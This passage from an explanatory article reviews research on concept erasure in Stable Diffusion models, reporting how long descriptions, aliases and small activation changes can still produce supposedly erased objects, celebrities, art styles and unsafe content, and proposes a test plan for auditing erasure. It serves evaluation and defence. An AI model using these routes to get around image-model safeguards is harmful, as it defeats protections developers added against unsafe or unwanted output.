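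Objects show the difference most clearly. Before erasure, names worked better than descriptions. After MACE, an object's name produced it only 1.4% of the time, but a long description still produced it 29.5% of the time, down from 76.8% in the unmodified model. The rate for variants fell from 59.1% to 9.5%.

The results for celebrities are little evidence that erasure extends to descriptions, even though they look excellent. The unmodified model drew the right celebrity from a description only 4% to 8% of the time, so the erasure methods had almost nothing to remove. Wei and colleagues make the same point. An erasure score is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's score.

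Unsafe content was the hardest to remove. Long descriptions produced it 39.4% of the time before erasure and 29.3% to 34.5% of the time afterwards. The fifth method, FMN, which started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, had essentially no effect on objects, even when the prompt named them.

A description can still work even if the erasure removed what the model had learned about the concept. One of the benchmark's descriptions of a dog mentions a loyal companion that has a wagging tail and is eager for a walk. A model could combine what it knows about tails, fur and other animals to draw something that a classifier accepts as a dog. This is less likely to work for a logo with an arbitrary design.

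### Damage to similar concepts

Erasure can also remove things that the developers wanted to keep. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for five concepts similar to each erased one, then checked whether the model could still draw them by name:

| Type of concept | Unmodified model | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.5% | 94.2% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 79.4% |
| Celebrities | 82.2% | 87.2% | 68.6% | 81.4% | 89.5% |
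| Art styles | 68.7% | 27.7% | 20.0% | 30.2% | 58.1% |
| Logos | 39.2% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 34.7% |

After "bicycle" was erased, for example, the models had trouble drawing motorbikes. The damage was worst for art styles. With ESD, styles similar to the erased one appeared 20% of the time, down from 69%, and randomly chosen styles fell from 67.5% to 31.3%.

A method can damage similar concepts more and still erase its target less thoroughly. For objects, ESD harmed similar concepts more than UCE or MACE did, and descriptions of the erased object also worked better after ESD than after the other two.

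### Erasure in 2026

Newer methods try to cover more of the ways people refer to a concept. Pham and colleagues argue that a name corresponds to a region of embeddings, not a single point. To show this, they added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church. An image classifier's top five guesses included a church 100% of the time without noise, 91% with a noise ratio of 0.3 and 54% with 0.5. An erasure method that changes the response to one exact embedding could miss much of this region.

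Their solution is to erase the name in many contexts while keeping each context the same:

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(\tau(c+c_e))-\epsilon_\theta(\tau(c+c_a))\rVert^2$$

Here *c* is the context, *θ* the original network and *θ*′ the edited one. For example, one training pair matches "Henry Cavill waving" with a neutral subject who is also waving. The two prompts differ only in the person, so the model should learn to change the person and keep the action.

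Using varied prompts without matching contexts did more harm to other objects. When the researchers added varied prompts to ESD to erase five objects, its success rate rose from 89% to 99%, but the rate at which it preserved other objects fell from 47% to 35%. With matched contexts, the success rate was 95% and the preservation rate was 73%.

Pham and colleagues added this training to five existing methods and had a vision-language model score the remaining likeness from 0 to 100. For ten celebrities, the score fell with all five methods; with ACE, for example, it fell from 29.5 to 13.5. For Mario, it fell with three methods but rose with two, from 21.8 to 26.6 with UCE and from 0.3 to 1.1 with ACE. The added training also made another of the methods, AP, better at resisting prompts that evoked Mario without naming him. But the training contexts all include the name, so the model isn't directly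 trained to handle a description without it.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which concepts had been erased. They tested whether a small, fixed change to the model's internal activity could bring a concept back without changing the prompt or the weights. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it clearly more often after this change than after a random change of the same kind.

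By this standard, they recovered the concept in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. They succeeded in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving art styles, characters or logos. These totals are somewhat inflated because they count the better of two versions of the test for each combination. In a new test on the erased concept "cat", the detector found cats in only 7 of 48 images, compared with none after the random change.

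Recovering a concept does not prove that the erased model still contained it. Shi and colleagues used the original model, which could still draw the concept, to derive the change that recovered it, so that change may have supplied some of the missing information. A failure to recover Pikachu is also weak evidence that the model no longer contains him, because a different change might have worked.

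Most of this evidence comes from old models. Shi and colleagues also tried one concept, a breed of dog, in FLUX.1-schnell. The detector found it in 11 of 48 images after their change and 8 of 48 after the random change, a difference too small to support a conclusion. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark published in September, covers only nudity and violence and leaves Stable Diffusion 2 and XL to future work. The percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore not apply to current models with language-model encoders.

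Like erasure based on one name, safeguards trained to refuse requests can miss a rare expression for a concept when they are trained on common words for it.

### A test plan

These results suggest testing a supposedly removed concept with several kinds of prompt, and running the same prompts on the original model if it is available. Without that comparison, a description that never produced the concept could be mistaken for evidence of successful erasure.

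| Prompt | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The usual name | The concept no longer appears | The measure works for this name, but other words might still produce the concept |
| Aliases, roles and common misspellings | The concept still appears | The measure missed some of the words linked to it |
| A similar name that refers to nobody well known | The concept appears about as often as with the real name | The rest of the prompt, or a lenient judge, may explain the result |
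| Keywords that often share captions with the name | The concept appears with details that the keywords didn't mention | The model has still learned the concept and can reach it without the name |
| Several accurate descriptions | The concept appears with distinctive details that the descriptions left out | The model is probably retrieving it, not just assembling the listed features |
| Names of similar concepts | They no longer appear | The erasure damaged more than its target |

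A similar name is especially useful for faces, as in the NAMESAKES experiments. For cartoon characters, a random one-letter change may be enough, since He and colleagues found that it usually stops the character from appearing.

The descriptions should deliberately leave out at least one distinctive feature, such as the letter M on Mario's cap. Pictures that contain only the listed features don't show whether the concept was removed.

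The tester should also record any rewritten prompt and count refusals separately. Asking the model in words whether it knows the character can't replace having it draw the character, as the modal aphasia experiments showed. People who judge the pictures shouldn't see the prompts, and the set should include look-alikes.

Finally, one picture per prompt is not enough. If a model draws a character 10% of the time, the chance that 30 independent pictures will all miss it is

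$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

Thirty pictures without the character are reasonable evidence that it appears less than about 10% of the time, but not that it never appears. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 such pictures. Using many descriptions is better than repeating one, because the wording affects the rate so much.

Suppose a model draws a character in 27 of 30 pictures when prompted with its name and in 12 of 30 when prompted with descriptions. After erasure, those counts fall to 0 and 10. The erasure has clearly broken the link between the name and the character. But the fall from 12 to 10 could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the erasure changed what the model draws from descriptions.
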